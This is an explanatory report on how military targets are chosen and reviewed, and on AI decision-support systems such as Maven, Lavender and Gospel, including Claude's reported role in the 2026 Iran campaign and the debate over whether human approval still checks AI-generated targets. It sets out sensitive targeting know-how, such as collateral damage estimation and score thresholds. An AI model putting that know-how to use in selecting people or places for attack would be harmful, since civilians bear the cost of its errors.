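# Human Review of AI-Generated Military Targets, and Whether Oversight Bodies Reduce Civilian Harm

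## How a target is chosen, checked and approved

Military targeting means deciding what to attack, with which weapon and on whose authority. Analysts have traditionally searched for targets by reading intercepted messages, studying photographs and building a file on each building or person that a commander might want to strike. Armed forces now give part of that search to AI decision-support systems, which find, rank or describe possible targets for people who then decide whether to strike. Examples include the American Maven Smart System and Israel's Lavender. A target recommendation is anything such a system puts forward for attack, and human review is any check by a person between the recommendation and the strike.

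Armed forces that use AI to generate targets say that a person approves every strike. That claim does not establish how much the person checks, or whether oversight bodies (offices outside the immediate strike team that set limits, check targets or investigate harm) reduce the number of civilians killed. Both depend on the procedure that the software feeds into, which is older than the software and similar across several Western forces. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense American, NATO and Australian doctrine into four phases: commanders set goals, staffs identify targets and match weapons to them, forces carry out the attack, and analysts assess the result.

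### Three legal duties

Review exists largely to keep attacks within international humanitarian law, the law that governs how wars are fought. Three duties matter most.

- **Distinction:** attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives. They may bomb an ammunition warehouse but not the clinic across the road.
- **Proportionality:** attackers may not go ahead if they expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. They may not level a full apartment block to kill one sentry at its door.
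- **Feasible precautions:** attackers must do everything practicable to verify the target and spare civilians. If they can get a recent satellite photograph, they may not rely on one from ten years ago.

The duties appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it, but lawyers widely regard the relevant articles as binding custom. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the American missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, explains that a military objective must contribute effectively to military action, and its destruction must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A building's use years ago does not determine whether it is a lawful target now, and in cases of doubt attackers must presume that a school is civilian. The United States adds that a commander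 who reasonably and honestly believes a target is lawful has met the duty of distinction.

Any earlier mistake about the target carries over into the proportionality judgment. If staff believe that a school is an empty barracks, they will forecast few civilian deaths, and the strike will look proportionate. The judgment therefore depends heavily on verification, which is also the most flexible of the duties because it requires only what is feasible with the time and resources available.

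### A planned target, from file to strike

Planners select deliberate targets in advance. One might be an ammunition warehouse beside an enemy airfield, with a clinic across the road. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), an American military manual, divides targeting into six phases: the commander's objectives and guidance, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision and assignment of forces, mission planning and execution, and assessment. Staffs may overlap or repeat these phases.

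Analysts reach the warehouse by starting with a larger system, the enemy's air defences, and narrowing to the airfields that serve them, then to the stores at one airfield. They estimate how much the enemy depends on the warehouse, how fast the enemy could replace it and how easily a weapon could damage it. They open an electronic target folder, which holds the intelligence, planning data and legal notes under an identification number. A code in a central intelligence database records the building's function. Other staff later search and sort by that code, so if a building coded as "ammunition storage" has since changed use, an officer who relies on the code starts with the wrong information.

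Once the warehouse's folder meets the required standard, the warehouse becomes a candidate target. The commander may then ask intelligence agencies to vet it, which means checking whether analysts have described its function correctly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against requiring vetting for every target, arguing that it would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the riskiest cases. An agency's doubts do not limit the commander's authority to strike. The next check, validation, is stricter. A board or similar body confirms that the target serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern the use of force in a particular operation. The warehouse can then join the joint target list, or a restricted list if, for example, commanders have ruled out certain weapons.

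Staff also keep a no-strike list in the same central intelligence database, separate from the target lists. It covers protected places such as hospitals, schools, embassies and places of worship. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) puts schools and medical facilities in the more sensitive of its two categories. A July 2024 edition has since replaced these rules, according to a Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus (2026), so details may have changed. Under the 2015 rules, staff first generate the list by searching the database for codes that mark protected functions. They compare it with the target lists whenever either changes, and check the target against the latest version before the attack. A protected place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, but normally only the regional commander or a designated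 representative may take it off the list. The rules make exceptions for urgent strikes on places with confirmed military use and for troops under fire from the place itself.

The list includes only sites that someone has entered, so analysts must also study images of the surroundings for sites it misses, such as a clinic that opened last year. The 2015 rules call for imagery no more than 90 days old. The operation's commander can extend that limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change nearby.

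Next comes the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilians whom the strike may kill or injure. The analysts who make it qualify in a five-day course. They work through five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would another weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission?
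4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Is the harm excessive in relation to the expected advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

To answer the question about range, analysts draw a hazard area around the target. Its radius combines the reach of the warhead's effects with the likely error in the weapon's delivery. That error has two parts: the radius within which 90 per cent of weapons land around the aimpoint (CE90), and the corresponding uncertainty about where the target really is (TLE90). The total is the square root of the sum of their squares:

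TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

With a delivery error of 6 metres and a location error of 8 metres, for example, the total is 10 metres.

The analysis has five levels. It begins with a radius wide enough for almost any conventional weapon in the American inventory. If nothing protected lies inside, the estimate is "low" and the analyst stops. If the clinic lies inside, the analyst goes up a level and shrinks the area by restricting the attack, for instance by requiring a guided bomb or a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground. The first three levels are meant to keep an unprotected person's chance of serious wounds below 10 per cent. The fourth limits blast damage to neighbouring structures to less than 1 per cent. If no restriction keeps the clinic outside the area, the analyst goes to level five and estimates casualties, using tables of population density where better information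 is lacking.

The collateral damage estimate assumes that the weapon works as designed and that the target is what analysts believe it to be. It does not count people walking or driving past, and it ignores secondary explosions, an obvious danger at an ammunition warehouse. A footnote in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 rules attributes most collateral damage incidents to misidentified targets, citing feedback from operations but no figures. If that is right, the most mathematical part of the procedure does not address the main cause of these incidents.

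Military lawyers at each level of command advise throughout on whether the target is lawful and how the rules of engagement apply. But Just Security points out that a legal review based on an outdated intelligence record will not expose the error in that record.

The commander of the operation then approves a ranked list of targets for the coming period, or delegates that approval. Strike approval authority, the power to consent to a given strike, moves to more senior officials as the expected harm grows. Under the 2015 rules, a casualty estimate above a cut-off set for the operation made a target "sensitive", which could send the decision to the secretary of defense or the president. The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch has defended such cut-offs because they forced commanders to discuss how many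 civilian casualties were acceptable. Under the 2018 manual, decisions can still be referred upward, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that no casualty figure alone should settle them.

Orders then go to a unit, whose planners confirm that the warehouse still matters and that its location is right. Before firing, the force needs positive identification, which is the required level of certainty that the target is a lawful military one. The manual lists ways to achieve this, including visual recognition, electronic signals and other sensor techniques, but does not express the required certainty as a percentage. These methods work better for aircraft and tanks than for buildings, because a crew can confirm that a building stands at the right coordinates without learning who uses it now.

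After the strike, analysts judge whether the weapon hit, whether the target still functions and whether to attack again. They also assess collateral damage, though this phase is mainly for measuring military effect.

### When the target will not wait

Dynamic targets are those that forces find and strike during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. Examples include a rocket launcher that has just left its shelter and a wanted commander who has just arrived at a known address. American forces handle them in six steps, called find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Some cases fall between planned and dynamic, because planners may prepare an attack in advance and leave its timing open until the target appears.

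Urgent targets get less preparation, but the legal duties and the check against the no-strike list stay the same. Staff may know much less about the target, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat its file as complete once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. A target that nobody expected is not on any target list, so operations staff validate it when it appears. If an aircraft carries both sensors and weapons, its crew may find, identify and attack a target with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". Commanders may also decide in advance to accept a higher risk to civilians for certain urgent targets, such as weapons of mass destruction.

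The collateral damage estimate changes most. An air controller, a forward observer or the aircrew may make a "field" estimate, typically by voice, instead of a certified analyst in an operations centre. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded form of the method that increases risk, and they want at least one certified analyst in the chain that approves the strike. It is hard for outsiders to establish how long these steps take in practice, because the detailed American procedures, in ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), have restricted distribution.

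### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, while an AI decision-support system does not carry out attacks. Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons only in the execution phase, whereas decision-support software can nominate and rank targets, track them during a mission and help assess the damage. An autonomous weapon that classifies a civilian as a fighter may attack at once, but if decision-support software makes the same error, a person has to act on it before anyone is hurt.

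The value of human approval depends on how closely the person scrutinises the target, and the line between human and machine decisions can blur. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which it fires without an operator's decision. Officials often describe the human role with the phrase "human in the loop". In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues for abandoning the phrase because it sets no threshold for the quality of a person's involvement. Whether the phrase applies also depends on how the task is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is "in the loop" if the task is driving the car, but only "on" it, as a supervisor, if the task is keeping a safe distance. DiNapoli also identifies a regulatory gap for AI in target development, the phase that produces target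 recommendations.

### Who oversees a strike

Few of the bodies that oversee this procedure vote on individual strikes, so "oversight board" is a loose name for them. The American body with the closest title, the joint targeting coordination board, mainly reviews priorities and coordinates the services' plans for the days ahead. It approves targets only if the commander has delegated that power, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn it against becoming too involved in tactical decisions. The various overseers differ in what they can do about a particular strike, and when.

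Commanders and their lawyers take part in the decision to strike. A commander can refuse a strike or demand a smaller weapon. A lawyer can object, but the commander makes the final decision.

Civilian-protection staff advise on targets, for example by pointing out a missing entry on the no-strike list or questioning analysts' judgement of what a building is used for. They may also serve as a red team, a group assigned to challenge a target identification made by another team. The Pentagon expanded this work through its civilian harm mitigation and response programme (CHMR), set up under a 2022 action plan. Advisers have no veto, so their effect depends on whether they see a target in time and whether the commander listens.

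Some strikes need the approval of senior officials, who can stop them by refusing. The Washington Examiner's *Drone strikes require 'near certainty' of target ID* describes earlier American rules for strikes on terrorists abroad, under which many proposals went to the president and others to the head of the agency that had suggested the target. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the rules also required near certainty that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. A distant official can insist on that standard but may know no more about the target than the staff who prepared the file.

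Investigators, inspectors general (a department's internal watchdogs) and legislatures usually act after a strike. They can expose errors, press for new rules or, in a legislature's case, withhold money. American military rules require commanders to report and investigate possible violations of the law of war. Punishment is harder because a war-crimes conviction generally requires proof of intent. When a strike results from stale data, Just Security considers dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that a particular service member had a duty to check and neglected it.

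## How AI systems produce target recommendations

AI software enters this procedure mainly during target development, and two designs have drawn most of the attention. The American Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and databases on one map, where an operator can go from a detected object to a strike order. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems analyze stored intelligence. According to press investigations, Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and Gospel proposes buildings as targets. Public information about all three systems comes from official statements, company documents and anonymous sources, so some details are better established than others.

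### The Maven Smart System

"Maven" can refer to either Project Maven or the Maven Smart System. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, started in 2017, that develops image-recognition models and other tools. The Maven Smart System is a software platform from the data company Palantir that displays the models' results beside other intelligence. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, bases its description of the platform on public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

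The Pentagon wanted such a platform because drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and because many sensors had their own data formats and terminals. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

The platform first combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a shared map that updates live. In 2024 the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. These probably include the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases of enemy sites, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*.

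Computer-vision models then search the images. Engineers train the models on pictures in which people have marked objects such as trucks and rocket launchers, and the models find similar shapes in new pictures. A yellow box appears around each possible target on the operator's screen, and analysts can confirm or correct the label. At the ammunition warehouse in the earlier example, the model might box and count the trucks at the loading bay, but analysts would need other evidence of what the trucks carry.

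The software compares detections with the databases to produce a list of candidates. While American planners prepared for the Iran war of 2026, Maven suggested targets, supplied exact coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. How Maven calculates importance is not public.

An operator who selects a target can ask which aircraft or other unit should attack it. An algorithm ranks the options, and the operator can compare the time, distance and fuel each requires. According to The Decoder, a technology site summarising a Guardian report, the system also considers weapon stocks and how well each weapon has worked on similar targets. It also reportedly uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike, a task that doctrine gives to military lawyers.

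The operator picks an option, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the sensor feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that staff previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. The formal approvals still apply, and the final one usually comes from a three-star commander, a former senior defence official told the Washington Post. But using a single screen removes some of the handovers at which a second person might have rechecked the evidence.

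In the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023–2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the platform to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. The quoted passage supports the claim about speed but gives no rate of wrong identifications.

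### What Claude did inside Maven

Claude is a large language model made by Anthropic. Trained on vast amounts of text, it can answer questions in ordinary language. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified military networks, and it connects the model to Maven through software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Palantir's documents describe one tool for analysing uploaded files, another for setting up assistants with access to an organisation's data, and a third for building small programs without writing code. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the Pentagon's mapping agency, told Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections.

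Reports disagree about how close Claude came to choosing targets in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives the narrowest account, in which the model scans and summarises documents and is a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. Defense One also reports that Claude does not directly recommend targets. It describes the model as a sophisticated interface that helps coordinate Maven's other parts, and as an add-on, because Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any language model.

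Other reports describe a larger role for Claude. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use Claude and Maven together to generate lists of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign-policy magazine, reports that Bloomberg's sources called Claude central to the system.

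Some of this conflict comes from wording. The Washington Post attributes the suggested targets to Maven, and the faster pace of the campaign to Maven and Claude together. Klare also describes the combined system, leaving open which component produces the list. Defense One's argument from age is weaker than it seems, since a newer component can take over an older one's work. The reports are most consistent if other models detect and rank objects while Claude retrieves information, summarises it and turns an officer's request into a query. No published record of Claude's use in Iran confirms this division of work.

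A model that only writes summaries could still affect who dies. If its summary of the warehouse's file left out a note about the clinic across the road, an officer who read only the summary would have no reason to ask about the clinic.

The benefit is just as hard to measure. An anonymous official at the mapping agency told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but CSIS does not report how either figure was calculated.

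Claude's place in Maven may also be temporary. In early 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms allowing "any lawful use" of the model, because it wanted to keep its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Klare writes that by May the military had recruited OpenAI and others to take over the work.

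### Lavender and Gospel

The main public account of Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. Its reporter interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. By their account, the military collects surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its data scientists give Lavender records of people they already consider members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender finds characteristics these people share, looks for them in everyone else, and gives almost every resident a score from 1 to 100. Officers choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held about 37,000 people.

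The characteristics may be ordinary. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a "target machine" much like Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often, though civilians in a war also lose phones and move house.

Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks that Lavender probably uses positive-unlabelled learning. Developers would train an ordinary classifier on confirmed fighters and confirmed civilians. In positive-unlabelled learning, they have confirmed examples of only one group, here the fighters, and many people whose status is unknown. Some of those people may also be fighters, so the developers cannot simply treat them all as civilians, and they lack a reliable set of civilians for measuring how often the system wrongly flags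 one. Human Rights Watch bases its view on a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of data science about a tool "for finding new terrorists". It believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. An article from West Point's Lieber Institute instead describes Lavender as ordinary supervised learning.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) reject the whole description, calling Lavender a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. They say that a person's inclusion in it cannot be the sole basis for an attack. In an earlier statement, published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to reconcile with the data-science chief's lecture, in which he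 said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He did not name Lavender, however, so he may have been describing another tool. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, notes that outsiders cannot fully check the press claims without access to the systems.

What Gospel does is less disputed. The IDF says that the system, Habsora in Hebrew, fuses large data sets and suggests physical objects that are more likely to have a military link. An analyst must then independently examine the basis of the suggestion, and an authorised officer must approve the target. In +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, intelligence sources said that the recommendations included the private homes of suspected militants, and that analysts' files on these homes contained a forecast of how many civilians an attack would kill. Human Rights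 Watch suspects that Gospel learns the same way as Lavender, but has less evidence for this.

Gospel greatly increased the supply of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said the AI-based target centre produced 100 new targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, whereas intelligence staff had at times found 50 a year in Gaza.

An analyst can check a box that Maven has put around a truck by looking at the picture again. Checking a score of 83 for membership of an armed group requires going back to the intercepted calls and contacts that produced it. The IDF says its analysts must make such independent checks, but officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said that for junior suspects the check often took seconds and established only that the target was male.

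### Old entries and loose labels

Some errors are in the data before a model processes it. An agency is responsible for keeping each site's entry in the American target database current. But analysts work from sets of targets that go back years, and a US defence official told the Washington Post that they may not notice changes on the ground. An outdated entry probably contributed to the Minab school strike. Software that combines sources faster will also pass on outdated entries faster unless it is programmed to check for signs of change. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, says supplying current, accurate data is the biggest challenge.

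Old data can also distort the estimate of civilian deaths. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found that the Israeli military had published, apparently by mistake, data that divided Gaza into 620 blocks. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the data, but the data resembled press descriptions of a system for tracking evacuations. If families have fled to another block and staff still rely on such figures, staff will underestimate how many civilians a strike there would kill.

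Training labels are another source of error. A source who worked with Lavender's data scientists told +972 Magazine that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry among the training examples. A model trained this way will give high scores to some people who communicate as rescue workers do. A later accuracy test will miss the problem if the testers use the same loose definition, because they will count a flagged rescue worker as a correct result.

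### The score threshold: a worked example

Even a model with good data and sound labels can flag many civilians, because fighters are a small part of the population. As an invented example, suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. A scoring system that catches 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 27,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians.

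- Fighters flagged: 90% of 30,000 = 27,000
- Civilians flagged: 1% of 970,000 = 9,700
- Civilian share of those flagged: 9,700 ÷ (27,000 + 9,700) = about 26%

More than a quarter of the people on the list are civilians, although the system is wrong about only one civilian in a hundred. In general, if *p* is the fighters' share of the population, *c* the share of fighters caught and *f* the share of civilians wrongly flagged, then:

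civilian share of the list = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*]

As *p* falls, civilians make up a larger share of the system's list. If the territory had only 3,000 fighters, the same system would list 2,700 fighters and 9,970 civilians.

Officers can change the result without touching the model, by moving the threshold. A lower threshold catches more fighters and flags more civilians. These figures, also invented, show how the exchange might go with 30,000 fighters:

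| Threshold | Fighters caught | Civilians wrongly flagged | Fighters on the list | Civilians on the list | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 18,000 | 970 | 5% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% |
| Low | 96% | 5% | 28,800 | 48,500 | 63% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low adds 1,800 fighters and 38,800 civilians to the list. About 96 per cent of the newly listed people are civilians, a far higher share than in the list as a whole. A commander who lowers the threshold after running out of targets is choosing from these newly listed people.

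A senior officer told +972 Magazine that in Gaza, on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The officer said the broader definition of who could be targeted at times included police officers and civil defence staff.

The same sources said that the military approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90 per cent were correctly linked to Hamas. Unlike the 90 per cent in the worked example, this figure is the share of people on the list who belonged there, so it already reflects how rare fighters are. If it held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 would have been there by mistake. But a sample drawn at one threshold cannot show the error rate at a lower one, and the military has not published the test.

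### From a name to a house

Lavender assigns scores to people, so the military also has to find a location for an air strike. +972 Magazine's sources described automated tools that connected each suspect to a phone and a family home. One of them, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when the suspect appeared to have entered the house. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm any further technical details.

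Phone data can identify the wrong person or the wrong location. People in Gaza often changed phones during the war or gave them to relatives. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a suspect had passed his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else, whom the military then bombed at home. Phone companies and intelligence services can estimate a phone's position from the cell towers within its range, but Human Rights Watch considers this too imprecise for a strike on a particular building, especially after power cuts and damage to the network.

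Such errors add to those from the score. At the middle threshold, the list of 36,700 people includes 9,700 civilians. If the system also linked 10 per cent of the fighters to the wrong house, again an invented figure, the list would include another 2,700 people who live somewhere else. Before review, about a third of the recommended houses would then contain no fighter, barring coincidence. The number of wrong strikes would depend on how many of these cases the reviewers caught.

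### From drone video to the Iran war

Project Maven began in 2017 to sort through drone footage from the Middle East. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its military work, and Palantir took over. The United States tried out early military AI in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm there. Israel opened its AI-based target centre in 2019 and used the centre's output in Gaza in 2021.

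After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the United States gave Ukraine a basic version of Maven to help it find Russian vehicles, people and buildings. In February 2024, a CENTCOM official said that computer vision had helped identify targets for American strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), no American official had previously said publicly that computer vision had helped identify targets for particular strikes.

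The United States used Maven on a much larger scale in the Iran war. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven existed. By 11 March, American forces had struck 5,500 targets and Israel had struck 3,400. Five people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that Israel was also using Maven. The White House put the American total at more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. These included over 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

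Those totals count everything American forces struck, and nobody has published the share that AI first proposed. The Washington Post reports that Maven identified the campaign's targets. Albergotti's sources say that the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, and that fixed sites such as bases came from lists people had compiled over decades. The Pentagon may be unable to tell which individual strikes involved AI. When Airwars asked about a student killed in the February 2024 attacks, a CENTCOM spokesperson first said there was no sign that AI had played a part, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those the official had described.

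Maven's use has kept growing, from about 20,000 users in May 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to CSIS and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record, a formal and lasting item in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of the fiscal year.

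## Does a human decision keep AI targeting under control? The two main views

American commanders have answered worries about Maven with the assurance that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, wrote in a March 2026 post quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Israeli military says much the same about its own systems. Critics generally accept that a person approves each strike, but they doubt that the person still exercises much judgment when software supplies so many targets so fast. Defenders reply that people already make deadly mistakes without such software and can make fewer with it.

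### The case for relying on human approval

Joseph Votel, who led CENTCOM from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that his command often left information unused because it had too few analysts. He therefore favours using AI to help select targets. The amount of information can be huge. At *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel held about three months into the war, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that Israel had collected roughly a million phone calls a day.

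People also miss things on screen. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, describes a drone strike that American forces were about to launch when a shepherd walked into view. An analyst took 40 seconds to notice him, but Maven detected him in less than a second when staff ran it on the same video. Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026) describes a live American raid in Maven's early days, during which an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen.

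Some Maven veterans go further. An American drone strike killed ten civilians during the 2021 withdrawal from Kabul. Maven played no part in it, and a member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. That claim is a guess. The shepherd case is better evidence because staff tested the software on the actual footage, but one clip cannot show how often the software would miss a shepherd in other footage.

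Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, makes a more careful argument. He told the panel that people sometimes hold machines to a higher standard than humans, and that analysts' biases worry him as much as over-reliance on software. He said only data can settle whether people or machines make more mistakes. He believes human error led to the Minab school strike, and that future software could catch such errors by flagging public maps that show a school. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) makes a legal point that defenders may not welcome. Attackers must take every feasible precaution, so better technology can raise the standard they have to meet. A force that owns software capable of finding the school may have a duty to run that check.

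Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, acknowledges that people and machines both make mistakes, and wants each to check the other. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, he says that software should process the data quickly while a person supplies context, military skill and legal intent. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, object that the software changes the person's role, because operators increasingly approve its results and spend less effort questioning the underlying intelligence. A system that outperforms an analyst when the two are tested separately could therefore still make their joint decisions worse. Shanahan partly agrees, since he wants reviews of the war to compare people alone, machines alone and the two together.

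Defenders also expect software to give analysts more time to check each target, because they would no longer spend 97 per cent of their hours gathering data, as Drew Cukor said they once did. Shanahan hoped for this too, but the pressure to find more targets has made him doubt it: "I used to say that all the time. I'm not sure now." Armed forces can just as easily use the time saved to strike more targets or employ fewer analysts.

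The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helps forces avoid harming civilians, developed an AI assistant and a layer of civilian data for Maven. The Pentagon says that in an Army exercise these cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent. Shoker and Dorsey reply that nobody has independently verified the figure, and that a faster check is not necessarily more accurate. The time was also saved on the checking itself, so the figure does not show that anyone checked more.

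Another defence rests on the chain of command. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* argues that analysts still verify intelligence, lawyers still review it, and a commander still decides and answers for the result. According to Albergotti, neither the military nor Palantir has shown any wish to remove people from the decision, although Palantir expects language models to take on more of the planning. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of human-rights groups, counters in Jewish World Review that the software has made the separation between recommending and carrying out a strike "dangerously thin". Extra levels of approval help only if someone at one of them checks new evidence, because officials who all read the same outdated file will probably make the same mistake.

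### Maven's accuracy in the field

Both sides need to know how often the software is right, and the published figures are mostly old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that about a week into Maven's first combat trials, at the end of 2017, an algorithm for drone video identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. But Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its early deployment in Somalia.

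The two figures may measure different things. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software puts boxes on 80 of them and on 100 rocks. It has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but 56 per cent of its boxes are wrong. A commander worried about missing an enemy will look at the 80 per cent, while a reviewer who has to clear false alarms will care more about the 56 per cent.

In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson explains that the early software judged each video frame separately, so its on-screen marks flickered and distracted the analysts, who soon stopped using it. The team also had to choose between marking objects with an outlined box or a solid blob, which could hide whatever a person was carrying on his shoulder.

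The models' accuracy fell when the surroundings changed. Models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. In Ukraine, snow and tanks with missing turrets caused the algorithms to make errors. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten false detections per square kilometre long after its deployment there. At that rate, reviewers would have to reject 200 false detections from one search of a 20-square-kilometre town.

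In a direct comparison made public in 2024, human analysts at the 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time, and Maven about 60 per cent. Using the software could still reduce the number of targets analysts miss. Suppose the figures are the shares of real targets that each finds, and that the software is just as likely to miss a target the analysts found as one they missed. Together they would miss only 6.4 per cent (16 per cent of 40 per cent). But if analysts look only where the software has drawn a box, the two can find no more than 60 per cent. Stanley's "human-machine team" could work either way, depending on whether analysts also search for themselves.

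Maven has since improved, by most accounts, but no comparable test of the current version is public. Feldstein told the panel he did not know the error rate in Iran, and that the information was either classified or did not exist. Stanley says his office tests its algorithms diligently, but Breaking Defense reports no accuracy figure from him. The Pentagon has been more willing to publish figures on use, reporting that classified use of Maven rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next during the Iran campaign.

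### The case that approval can lose its substance

The critics' most familiar argument is about the volume of targets. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Feldstein calculated that 1,000 strikes in a day leave about 70 seconds for each decision if they are made one after another, though the exact figure is 86 seconds. Neither number is a measured review time. Reviewers may have more time than this, because several teams can work at once and staff prepare many targets long before a war. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers also recheck planned targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

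The United States struck about 340 targets a day in the first 38 days of the Iran war. By a rough calculation, spending an hour on each would have required about 14 reviewers on duty at all times, which is well within the means of a large military. At 5,000 targets a day, it would require more than 200. It is harder to add senior commanders to approve the targets. If one commander approved all 340 in a 12-hour day, each would get about two minutes, and at 5,000 a day each would get less than nine seconds. The pace in Iran did not rule out careful staff work, but it probably left senior commanders dependent on it. Shanahan expects that their discussions of most targets were very brief.

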